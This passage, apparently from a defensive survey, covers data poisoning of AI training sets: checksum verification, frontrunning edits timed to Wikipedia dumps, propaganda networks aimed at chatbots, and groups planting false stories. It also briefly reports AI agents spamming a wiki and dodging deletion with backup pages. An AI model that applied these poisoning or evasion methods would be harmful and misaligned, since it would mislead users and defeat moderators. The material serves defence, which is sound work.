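The program's instructions recommend verification to users who want to be "extra safe" and warn that some of the rejected images are still good. Leaving the option off by default is understandable given the Conceptual Captions figures, but many users will never find out that it exists. A better default might be to compare checksums whenever a list includes them, save the mismatches in a separate folder, and let the user decide whether to keep them.

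CommonPool has the same arrangement on a larger scale. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced it, lists a SHA-256 value for every image as a "Safeguard for data poisoning" and tells users to download the images with *img2dataset*. As *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out, each user has to scrape the web again to obtain the dataset. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports one such attempt. Of 371.8 million addresses from DataComp, 76.1% returned a file, so nearly a quarter gave nothing to verify with a checksum. Usable images came from 39.6% of the addresses, and most of the later losses were due to images below a minimum size.

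Newer datasets often include checksums from the start. *CHICO* (de Oliveira and Costa, 2026) collects 83,852 images of museum objects and other cultural heritage. It publishes the images' addresses and checksums, and users download the pictures themselves under each item's own licence. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a set of photographs for detecting dog mess, is also available through file-sharing networks that, like Software Heritage, identify data by its checksum.

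Some curators still choose MD5, an old hash function. The ultrasound collection SonoCorpus, described in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026), has a manifest with an MD5 value for each file. Researchers broke MD5 long ago, and anyone can now make two different files with the same value. An attacker who contributes a file to a dataset could therefore prepare a second file in advance to replace it. *Trainwreck* warns more broadly that an attacker may easily alter poisoned data to match the MD5 value of the original, but this overstates the risk for files the attacker had no part in making, because nobody has a practical way of matching an existing MD5 value. MD5 is fine for finding damaged downloads and duplicates, but SHA-256 is just as easy to use, so a new dataset has no good reason to rely on MD5.

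### What a matching checksum leaves open

A matching checksum proves only that the user has the same bytes that the curator hashed, so a picture that was already poisoned when the curator collected it will pass.

Carlini and colleagues state that their defence assumes an honest curator whose list nobody has tampered with. If the curator is dishonest, a signature shows who is responsible and a public log shows that everyone received the same bad data, but neither would have warned the first user.

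Many sources don't provide checksums. A developer can compute its own after downloading a file, which will reveal any later change to that copy but can't show whether the first download was correct. Two people who downloaded the same file at different times or from different places can at least compare checksums to find out whether they received the same data.

Checksums can't restore lost files. *UMAMI* (2026), a collection of 20,492 images for research on dietary advice, lost five pictures when other files overwrote them. For three more, the curators could find only versions that looked like the originals but weren't identical. The checksums would confirm the right file if it turned up, but a second copy stored elsewhere would have prevented the loss.

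Verifying a dataset does not prove that a model learned from it. A company could publish the root hash of a clean dataset and train on something else. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its hash tree protects the records about training but can't show that the training followed them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) tries to solve this with a chain of records that the developer produces during training, which outsiders could use to check whether a particular item was included. When only the finished model is public, the method can reveal data that the developer used without declaring it, but outsiders also need access to the training data to detect that declared data was left out.

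## Taking snapshots of sites that anyone can edit

Checksums don't protect against a bad edit that was already on the page when someone copied it. An attacker can exploit this by editing a page shortly before a scheduled copy, which is called frontrunning poisoning. Carlini and colleagues described this attack and split-view poisoning in the same study, with Wikipedia as their main example of frontrunning.

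### How Wikipedia made its dumps in 2022

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, calls its snapshots dumps. In 2022 its software started a dump of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of every month. The software divided the articles into blocks of consecutive ID numbers, and several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block in ascending order. The job took nearly a day, so a dump with a single date contained articles copied many hours apart.

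The obvious way to back up a database is in order of ID, and the designers probably saw no reason to keep that order secret. But each dump followed the same order at nearly the same pace, so outsiders could use earlier dumps to estimate when the next one would reach a particular article.

A dump that includes a bad edit keeps it even after a volunteer repairs the live article. The next dump will contain the repair, but a developer who has pinned the earlier one may train on the bad version for years.

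### What the study estimated

The researchers made no edits, because they thought testing the attack on the live site would be unethical. They worked only from published dumps and logs of past edits. They could usually predict to within about half an hour when the software would copy an article. The true copying times aren't public, so they had to estimate those too, which added as much as another half-hour of uncertainty. They concluded that an attacker could get within an hour of the right time on average.

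To find out how long bad edits last, they searched the comments on 18 months of edits, up to June 2022, for phrases that editors often use when they undo something. They assumed that the edit just before each reversion was the bad one. Half of the reversions came within about five minutes, but about 32% took more than an hour and 10% more than a day. The real delays are probably longer, since the damage sometimes dates from an earlier edit.

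An attacker's edit misses the dump if it comes after the software has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer undoes it before the copy is made. Allowing for both, the researchers estimated that up to 6.5% of English articles were open to frontrunning. They were cautious about timing, counting doubtful cases as failures and allowing only one attempt per article. But they also assumed that nobody would stop the attacker, and Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals, which would lower the figure. At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles in one dump (the number of documents that worked in the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues) would have to make about 3,850 bad edits, and volunteers would probably notice well before the attacker finished.

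The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a collection of Wikipedia text for training multilingual models. The share of articles open to frontrunning ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of the 35 editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mostly because their dumps were more predictable. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less from one dump to the next, so an attacker's estimate would be more accurate.

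Some of the lowest figures are misleading, because the editions they describe may be no safer than the others. In small editions with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, the researchers had little data to estimate past copying times, so their cautious method counted more attempts as failures.

### Copying articles in random order

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences, both of which Wikimedia would have to carry out. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a fixed period, such as 24 hours. An attacker who doesn't know when an article's turn will come can't be sure of success unless the bad edit lasts for the whole period. The study puts the average time to catch a bad edit at 2.5 hours. The chance that the software copies the article during those hours is 2.5/24, so the share of articles protected is about

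1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

That is probably slightly optimistic. If 10% of bad edits last more than a day, they alone contribute at least 2.4 hours to the average, which leaves almost nothing for the others. If the 22% lasting between an hour and a day last six hours on average, the protected share is about 84%.

An attacker who knew the exact minute of copying would succeed nearly every time under the old system, but only about one time in ten if articles were copied in random order. The study's estimate that 6.5% of articles are exposed without random order is lower than this 10% because it assumes an attacker with imperfect timing and counts every doubtful case as a failed attack. Random order gives weaker protection against someone with many accounts who puts the bad edit back each time a volunteer removes it.

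### Holding a snapshot before release

The other defence is to make the copy, wait, and correct it before publication. During the wait, Wikimedia would apply reversions by trusted editors to the copy and ignore all other new edits. Starting the copy a day later instead wouldn't help, because the attacker could also wait a day. The reversions have to come from trusted editors, or attackers could use false reversions to delete good text.

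According to the study, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many uncaught. These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so the share of all bad edits caught must be lower.

### Wikimedia's exports in 2026

Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the study appeared, and the researchers later sent it their proposed defences. It has since rebuilt much of its dump system, mainly to make it simpler and more reliable. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, records the January changeover. Wikimedia began publishing new exports alongside the old dumps and cut both from two a month to one. The dump due on 20 January never started, and Wikimedia had not warned anyone, so some users' programs broke.

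Wikimedia now tells people to use the new exports instead of the old dumps of page text. It still regularly produces one old file, pages-articles, which contains the articles without the discussion pages and has no equivalent in the new system. In September 2025 the parts of this file still covered consecutive ranges of ID numbers, so there is no sign that Wikimedia had randomised the order.

The new exports come from internal tables, one of which holds the current revision of every page. The software updates this table once a day, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, and starts writing it out to files on the 1st of the month. A second table holds the full edit history. In a test described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, exporting the history of English Wikipedia took just over 26 hours.

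None of these engineering notes mentions a random order or a holding period, so developers should assume that Wikimedia has adopted neither. An early plan, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, set a maximum delay of two days for publishing the files, but no minimum. The closest thing to a holding period is in a separate service, which Wikimedia calls experimental, that publishes only new edits. Each run covers edits up to 12 hours before it starts, but it publishes every revision in that interval, including bad ones.

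Random order would probably do little to protect the new exports. An edit on the live site gets into an export only through the table, so the time of the table's last update should matter more than the order in which the software writes the files. A holding period would still work. The 6.5% estimate describes the old process, and the figure for the new one could be higher or lower. Monthly publication gives an attacker half as many chances a year, but a poisoned dump remains the latest one for longer.

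The table can also be incomplete. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review* reports that on one day in August 2025, about 0.3% of new revisions across all wikis were missing or inconsistent. If one of these is a revert, the export may contain the vandalism even though a volunteer fixed it in time. That August's monthly check of all revisions found problems equal to about one revision in eight for the Igbo Wikipedia, compared with 0.04% overall. An engineer later pointed out that such counts overstate the gaps because some of the missing revisions had since arrived.

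Wikimedia has improved its checksums. Its old dumps came with MD5 and SHA-1 values, while each wiki's new export has a list of SHA-256 values, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* explains. The software writes the list only after a successful export, so a missing list means the export is unfinished or has failed.

Developers should also compare the size of each new dump with the previous one. *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* (OloffTheMeta, 2025) reported an English dump file of 74.9 gigabytes instead of the usual 25 or so. Another user noticed that the checksum lists were far too short. The separate parts of the dump were fine, but a Wikimedia engineer found that the job that joins them into one file had run four times, and suspected that each restart had added the same articles to the unfinished file again.

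### What a developer can do alone

A developer doesn't have to wait for Wikimedia to hold back its snapshots. Someone who wants the October dump can wait until November and look up what happened to each article after the copy. Here is the history of an invented article about a small town:

```
revision   date          change                         later history
1          3 September   adds a paragraph on the mill   still there in November
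2          1 October     changes the mayor's name       reverted by revision 3
3          1 October     restores revision 1            still there in November
```

Suppose the October dump contains revision 2. The November history shows that somebody reverted it, so the developer uses revision 1 instead. This amounts to a one-month holding period.

Comparing only the two dumps is easier but less informative. It shows that the mayor's name changed back, but not whether someone undid vandalism or the town really had a new mayor for a few weeks. It is still a good way to find suspicious passages, especially text that appears in one dump but not the next.

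The full history runs to terabytes of text, but Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* offers a smaller monthly dataset. It lists every edit since 2001 without the article text, gives the number of edits each user has made, and marks which revisions were reversions and which ones editors later reverted. A developer can therefore accept only reversions by people with, say, 500 earlier edits, as a rough substitute for Wikimedia's trusted editors. Developers who have the full text can use wikiq, a program from Community Data Science, to detect reversions and measure how long the words added in each edit survived.

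Developers can also do the randomising themselves by using the full history to take each article as it stood at a secret, randomly chosen moment in the past month. A bad edit that lasts 2.5 hours then has a 2.5/720 (about 0.35%) chance of being in the version they take. This is much better than random order over a single day, although an attacker can still improve the odds by repeating the edit.

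A developer can also drop very recent edits, for instance by using the version of each page that was current a week before the dump. An attacker who learns of this rule can edit a week earlier, so the developer should also require that the chosen version stayed on the page for some days without anyone reverting it.

Some language editions of Wikipedia have a formal review system. On the German Wikipedia, experienced editors mark revisions as free of obvious vandalism, but they don't check every fact. Readers normally see the latest marked version, and a developer can select marked revisions using the database tables that Wikimedia publishes separately. English Wikipedia uses a similar system on only a small share of its pages.

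### The loss of freshness

Most of an encyclopedia changes little in a month, and training and testing a large model usually take longer than that. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, considers a snapshot "usually fine" for pretraining and adds that it helps to know the exact cutoff. For products that answer users' questions, it recommends up-to-date data. Wikimedia Enterprise sells such data, but the distinction is sensible, because a month's delay in learning about an election matters much less in pretraining than in a search tool that users ask for the current president's name.

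A rule that prefers older revisions mainly loses new articles and coverage of recent events. A page created the day before the dump has no older version, so the developer has to leave it out or accept it unchecked. The bigger concern is that the rule can undo corrections. If an editor has just removed a false accusation against a living person, the rule would bring it back. It is therefore better to delay additions but accept removals at once, even if this occasionally lets an attacker remove good text.

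### Plausible edits and thinly watched editions

All of these methods rely on somebody noticing the bad edit. The study's data on reversion times leave out edits that nobody caught. An attacker who moves a date by a year, or adds a believable sentence with a reference to an obscure book, may not need to time the edit. Carlini and colleagues also warn of gradual changes that look valid to human reviewers and affect only what a machine learns. Hu and colleagues got their best results with ordinary prose, which a volunteer is less likely to remove than gibberish. If such an edit survives for a year, a developer who measures how long text lasts will trust it more.

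The survival of text is very weak evidence of its quality if nobody watches the article, and small language editions probably have many unwatched articles. On 28 August 2025, Wikimedia's internal table contained 29 new revisions for the Sinhala Wikipedia, 48 for Kannada and 49 for Igbo. The German edition had more than 23,000 on one day that October. One dedicated volunteer could check 29 edits in an evening, but perhaps nobody would check them when that volunteer was away.

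Abuse can last for days on a quiet site. The programmer Simon Willison describes how AI agents began posting long lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, on 24 May 2026. A moderator noticed nine days later, so a snapshot held for one day would still have contained most of the spam. The agents returned in mid-June and made about 13,000 edits in a week. After the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, they created backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

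The spam on DSEWiki was easy to recognise, but a false sentence in correct Sinhala is much harder to spot for a developer with no Sinhala speakers on its staff. Leaving out the small editions would avoid the problem, but multilingual collections often rely heavily on Wikipedia. Google, for example, trained its multilingual BERT model entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Small editions also have few edits to check. The Sinhala Wikipedia gets 29 a day, or fewer than 900 a month, so a developer could pay a fluent reader to go through all of them.

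## Using crawls of the open web

A developer could pay someone to read every edit to the Sinhala Wikipedia, but a web crawl has too many pages to check this way. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl has collected over 300 billion pages, and estimates that they contain more than 100 trillion tokens and that 3 to 5 billion pages are added each month. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, gives a lower estimate of about 2 billion pages a month.

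Even a small crawl would be hard to check, because most web pages have no volunteers watching for bad edits, no public history of changes and no approved original to compare them with.

### What Common Crawl publishes

Common Crawl publishes a new release roughly every month and names it after the year and week of the crawl. Each release has tens of thousands of compressed files containing what the servers sent, and a separate set containing only the extracted text. An index lists each page's address, when it was fetched and where it is in the files, so a developer can count or download the pages from a single domain.

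Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the scripts on a page, which sometimes keeps propaganda out by accident. Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites republish state media. Most of these sites load their articles with a script, and DFRLab found no article text in any of the several pages it checked in Common Crawl. Press releases on the same sites need no script, so the crawler saved them in full.

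Every saved page has a SHA-1 checksum, which a developer can use to confirm that a download is intact or to find exact copies at different addresses. The checksums come from the same place as the pages, so they offer little protection against an intruder who could change both. Developers also can't use them to check whether a site sent the crawler the same text it sends everyone else. Each request includes the crawler's name, so a server can recognise the crawler and send it a different version of the page.

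Comparing a page's checksums between releases doesn't help much either, because the checksum will change every time if the page shows the current date, and a false story on an abandoned blog will keep the same checksum for years.

### Domain lists and domain history

The easiest check is an allowlist, which means the developer takes pages only from approved domains. The Common Pile built its web section this way. An allowlist keeps out new propaganda sites unless somebody approves them, but it also excludes all the small, honest sites that nobody had time to look at. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who later comments on an approved site or breaks into it.

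A developer using a blocklist takes everything except the listed domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly thorough example. The Latvian company Tilde trained TildeOpen, an open model for 34 European languages, mostly on existing web datasets. The team examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language, then used public lists and its own to block unsafe and low-quality sites. It also blocked outlets that spread Russian state propaganda, including some whose content the European Union bans anyone from distributing. The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text.

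A blocklist contains only sites that somebody has already noticed. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. A blocklist from January 2024 would probably have missed most of them. Developers should therefore apply the newest list to their old crawl releases before each training run.

Searching addresses for suspicious words is a poor substitute for a list. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi looked for the network in Common Crawl by searching for addresses containing "pravda", the Russian word for truth. That is a sensible way to begin an investigation, but as a filter it would also remove *Ukrainska Pravda*, an independent Ukrainian newspaper, and the Slovak daily *Pravda*. It would probably also miss many of the network's own sites, since about 40 have names that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios'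 *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

A domain's registration record gives the date it was created. Excluding very young domains removes new spam sites, but also new local newspapers and the websites of new companies. Spam operators can also get past the filter by waiting until their domains are old enough. The sitemap of the English-language Pravda site, a directory of its pages, goes back to 2023. If the domain is as old as that, a one-year minimum age would have let in most of the site's pages that Common Crawl collected between November 2024 and November 2025.

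Changes of ownership are a better warning sign, because buying a lapsed domain is a cheap way to get its good reputation. The creation date changes if a domain lapses completely and someone registers it again, but it stays the same if the owner sells the domain first, and many registries hide the names that would reveal the sale. A sudden change of language or subject on a site can reveal some of these sales, but harmless sales can cause the same change, such as when a bakery closes and sells its domain to a dentist. A developer could have such sites checked manually instead of dropping them automatically.

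### Deduplication and quality filters

Deduplication means removing repeated text. TildeOpen's developers first deleted repeated lines, such as advertisements and menus. They then used a program that divides each paragraph into overlapping five-word sequences and marks the paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its sequences have appeared before. If more than half of a document's paragraphs are duplicates, the whole document counts as a duplicate.

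Deduplication that compares five-word sequences catches a story pasted onto a hundred sites. However, it keeps whichever copy the program read first, so it can remove a newspaper's original and leave a propaganda site's reprint in the corpus. It also removes legitimate repetition, such as a news agency's report in several papers. It misses translations and thorough paraphrases, which share few five-word sequences with the original.

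Deduplication takes more computing resources for languages with the most data. The TildeOpen team could not run its deduplication program on its English data and relied on whatever deduplication the original curators had done. For French and German, it compared documents only within each source, so an article that appeared in two sources could be kept twice.

Quality filters remove text that looks badly written or useless, and some are simple rules. TildeOpen's developers dropped documents with fewer than 50 words, more than 11% digits by character count, or fewer than about one punctuation mark per 83 characters. Such rules catch broken pages and machine-generated junk, but they also remove tables of football results, which contain too many digits, and poems without punctuation.

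Other filters use a classifier, a model that gives each page a score. Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu, an English web corpus, by scoring pages from 0 to 5 for educational value and dropping everything below 3, which removed 92% of the text. Such a classifier should reject the half-gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used. It is much less likely to reject a well-written article containing a false claim, because it scores how a text reads and cannot check facts.

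For this reason TildeOpen's developers added a topic filter for Russian. They used a statistical method to sort the documents into 200 groups by the words they contained, then removed the groups with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, surely including a lot of propaganda, but also any independent Russian reporting on the war and ordinary history articles that landed in the same groups. Bergmanis and colleagues justify the filter by the scale of Russian state manipulation, and believe nobody had filtered training data this way before. A developer who wanted the model to answer questions about Russian history would need to get good sources elsewhere.

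Language selection, quality filters and deduplication together remove most of a crawl. When the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi made RefinedWeb, an English corpus, from Common Crawl in 2023, language selection removed about half of the documents. Quality filters removed roughly half of the rest, and deduplication roughly half of what remained, leaving about 12% of the original documents. These steps make a model better and cheaper to train, but a high removal rate is weak evidence that they remove much deliberate poison.

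### Counting how many sites agree

A developer could also accept a claim only if several independent sites make it. Suppose that one site in ten would publish a particular false claim. If three sites decide independently, the probability that all three publish it is

0.1³ = 0.001

If two of the three sites copy the third, the probability is still 0.1, and their agreement adds no evidence. The probability would also be 0.1 with 150 copying sites, although the claim would look extremely well supported to someone who simply counted sites.

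The Pravda sites, for example, publish hardly anything of their own. Axios reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that they reprint Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes how false stories spread through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce them. Before counting, the developer would have to merge sites that share an owner, a server or large amounts of text. This still fails if the coordinated sites have reworded the story and hidden their owners.

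Honest sites often share a source too. A hundred newspapers may print the same agency report, which is only one piece of reporting. Many true facts, such as a village library's opening hours, appear on only one site. The rule would remove most of what a crawl offers beyond an encyclopedia, so it makes more sense as a test for a few sensitive claims than for a whole corpus. Even then, it works badly if hardly anyone except the propagandists has written about the subject.

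### The Pravda network in chatbots' answers

The Pravda network is probably the best-documented attempt to influence AI models through the web. Bergmanis and colleagues cite counts of more than 190 sites and of 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". This is a plausible inference from how the sites behave, but some of the evidence also fits ordinary publishing. For example, DFRLab found that the English-language site provides a sitemap for crawlers, but normal news sites do the same for search engines, although many now block AI crawlers.

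Researchers have since tested whether chatbots repeat Kremlin claims. NewsGuard published an audit in March 2025, and infoDOCKET (2025) reproduces its figures. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) later reported a smaller test, and UTS (2025), an Australian university, also gives the main results. Three more tests appeared in late 2026: *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026), from an organisation that tracks disinformation; *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga; and *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), from Princeton.

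| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims that the network had spread, on 10 chatbots | 34% of answers repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no answer |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims, on four chatbots | 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites |
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage, on two models | 70% and 71% of 128 answers each repeated contested or false claims |
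| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 answers about the Latvian election, from four assistants | Sources linked to hostile states appeared in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions about Ukraine, on five models | Under 10% of answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with it, and fewer for ordinary questions |

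The results differ partly because the studies used different questions. GDI chose subjects on which a chatbot would find little except Kremlin-aligned sites, so its 70% is closer to a worst case than to what most users see. The Latvian study counted citations, and most of the answers that cited a state outlet were still accurate.

Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they used too few questions. A small sample makes a result less certain, but it doesn't by itself raise the figure. The choice of claims and 21 months of improvement in the models seem at least as likely to explain the gap between the pair's figure and NewsGuard's. Greene and Shapiro's figure is encouraging, since many of their questions came directly from propaganda and they collected nearly 90,000 answers.

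Researchers also disagree about why chatbots use these sources. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, treats these voids as a likely target for manipulation. The Latvian results don't fit this explanation well. Sources linked to hostile states appeared most often on well-documented topics, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to such sources. Most of these citations went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources in each language, because it didn't get worse as the election approached. Data voids may still explain the answers on obscure subjects, which were the ones GDI tested.

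This matters less for choosing training data than the headlines suggest, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page that wasn't in its training data. The company can fix the answer the same day by blocking the site. To find out what a model learned in training, researchers have to test it without a search tool.

### Evidence from trained models

DFRLab tested the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also completed a Chinese state broadcaster's press release about a documentary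 on the Iraq War.

The same test found no trace of *Reliable Russian News*, a site from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. Either Meta's filters removed them or the model saw each text too rarely to memorise it. A crawler's archive is therefore not a reliable list of what a model has learned. Even if a model has memorised an article, the finished assistant may not present the article's claims as true.

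Nobody could run this test on most of the Pravda network's articles, because the network published them after Llama's data ends in December 2023. Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, or roughly one page in 7.5 million across the whole archive. DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models "almost certainly", and states that only complete retraining can remove such material once a model has learned it. Both claims go beyond the evidence. No test has yet shown that the Pravda pages affect a trained model, and Souly and colleagues weakened planted behaviours with further training on clean data.

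There is better evidence that ordinary state media ends up in training data. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large multilingual web corpus, for five-word sequences from news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of those in Chinese. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. A source that makes up a small part of a corpus can therefore supply much of the training text on one subject.

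The team then trained Llama-2-13b, an older Meta model, further on this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese, compared with about 50% expected if the training had no effect. The change also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with a similar writing system.

The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but the effect is probably smaller in ordinary training. The 6,400 documents were concentrated at the end, whereas in a normal corpus they would be scattered among billions. Waight and colleagues also found that human judges rated commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions as more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of comparisons. That fits their explanation, although other differences between Chinese and English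 text could contribute.

Most of the filters would let this material through. The articles are well written, they come from long-established newspapers, and so many sites reprint them that a rule based on agreement between sites would favour them. Blocking the newspapers' own domains would miss the reprints. A developer who wants balance on Chinese politics will probably have to add other Chinese-language sources, since removing every match would also remove much of the Chinese text on the subject.

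### Poison Fountain and the Reddit groups

Some campaigners openly want to damage AI models. Poison Foun​tain, which started in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links on their pages that lead crawlers to bad training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The organisers promise a practically endless supply of poisoned data. An insider told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The same insider also claimed that the project's members work at major American AI companies.

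Those are the organisers' statements, and Landymore reports no measured effect on any model. The finding that 250 documents can be enough doesn't apply well here, because those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. Assorted bugs would more likely cause a general decline, which Halder and colleagues found depends on the share of bad data, so the project would need a very large number of participants. If its links lead to a few servers, a developer can block those. If website owners copy the code onto their own pages, developers could find many of the bugs by running tests, although few could afford to test everything they crawl.

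The Reddit group r/poisonai invents false stories for AI systems to pick up. It had 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it began, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success came in June, when an AI-written summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo said that Donald Trump had died of rabies after JD Vance bit him. The group had spread the story through posts, and *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, adds that fake screenshots and an imitation website helped make it look credible. A program that counts sources could treat the posts, screenshots and website as separate confirmations.

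This was an effect on live search. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, lists the models DuckDuckGo uses, all supplied by other companies. One of them, Claude 4.5 Haiku, came out the year before, so that model at least can't have learned the story in training. DuckDuckGo's summary later appeared correct again. AdNews quotes an academic who considers such groups very effective, but it reports no measurement of their effect on a trained model.

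Posts from r/poisonai could still end up in later training data. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because it is clearly satire. Human readers can see that, but a sentence copied out of the group may lose the context that shows it is a joke. A developer who collects Reddit posts should record which group each post came from and exclude those from r/poisonai.

Companies use similar methods to sell things without disclosing it. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes how sellers of peptides, which some people take in the hope of health benefits, flooded a group for "biohackers" with promotional posts. This kind of commercial spam may well be a bigger problem for a corpus than the rabies story, because it resembles normal advice and sellers have a reason to keep posting it.

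### How well filtering finds poison

Evidence from real corpora and simulations is mixed on how well filtering works. TildeOpen's blocklists left propaganda in the data. Llama could recall phone numbers and web addresses from press releases by Glassbridge-linked firms, so Meta's filters must have missed those releases. In simulations by Graf and colleagues, ordinary filters discarded most planted comments, but enough got through for a large campaign to work.

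*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a review from an Israeli security institute, concludes that screening tools struggle with poisoned text designed to look valid, and that no single defence is reliable. This agrees with those results, but the review's examples are less careful. It lists attacks on Wikipedia and LAION among its real-world cases, but Carlini and colleagues, who studied both, altered neither.

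Spot checks don't solve the problem. Banerjee and Aarne warn that as corpora grow, sampling and manual inspection become less likely to find a small amount of poison. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and reviewers read a random million. The probability that they see even one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 2.5%

They would have to read about 28 million to have an even chance, and then recognise the document when they saw it.

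Large campaigns are easier to find. If the same corpus contained 40,000 pages from one propaganda site, a random sample of a million pages would include about four of them. A reviewer who recognised one could look up its domain in the index and remove the rest of the site's pages.

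## Accepting data from crowds, users and community uploads

Unlike pages in a crawl, contributions from individuals have no domain to look up, so the developer has to trace them by account, and one person can open many accounts. How much harm an account can do depends on the kind of contributor:

| Contributor | What they can change | What the developer usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | The labels, rankings and texts assigned to them | Work history; the crowdsourcing platform also has payment details |
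| Volunteer | Whatever the project lets them write or rate | An account name and past contributions |
| User of a chatbot | Their own prompts and ratings, but not the model's replies | An account and its past use |
| Stranger who uploads a dataset | Every file, the description and any code for loading the data | An account name and whatever the uploader chose to write |

Only the company that runs a chatbot sees users' ratings of its answers, so no outsider can correct a dishonest rating. Wikipedia's editors are also volunteers, but anyone can see and undo their edits.

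### How OpenAssistant checked its volunteers

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 people wrote roughly 153,000 messages in 35 languages. They played both the user and the assistant, and labelled and ranked each other's messages.

Limits on accounts are the simplest safeguard. OpenAssistant allowed each account at most eight unfinished tasks within five minutes, which slows a script. The published settings include no cap on a person's total contributions, and a small number of volunteers wrote a large part of the dataset. The team suspects some of them may have automated their entries. A cap on each account's share of the finished dataset would limit the damage any one account could do.

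Test questions, whose answers the developer already knows, work well for tasks with a right answer, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that items in preference tasks, where people choose the better of two replies, have no correct label. The developer can still include a few obvious pairs to catch people who click at random, but a careful attacker will answer those honestly and give false answers to other items. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers differ widely in how they select and check annotators, and often don't explain their choices.

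OpenAssistant relied more on having several people judge the same text. Three people reviewed each message, which needed a score of at least 0.6, or two approvals out of three if each review counts as a yes or a no. Three people also ranked the replies to each prompt, and the software merged their rankings with Tideman's method, a voting system that accepts the strongest preferences first and skips any that contradict them. For example, if two people rank three replies A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C, all three put C last and two of the three prefer A to B, so the merged ranking is A, B, C.

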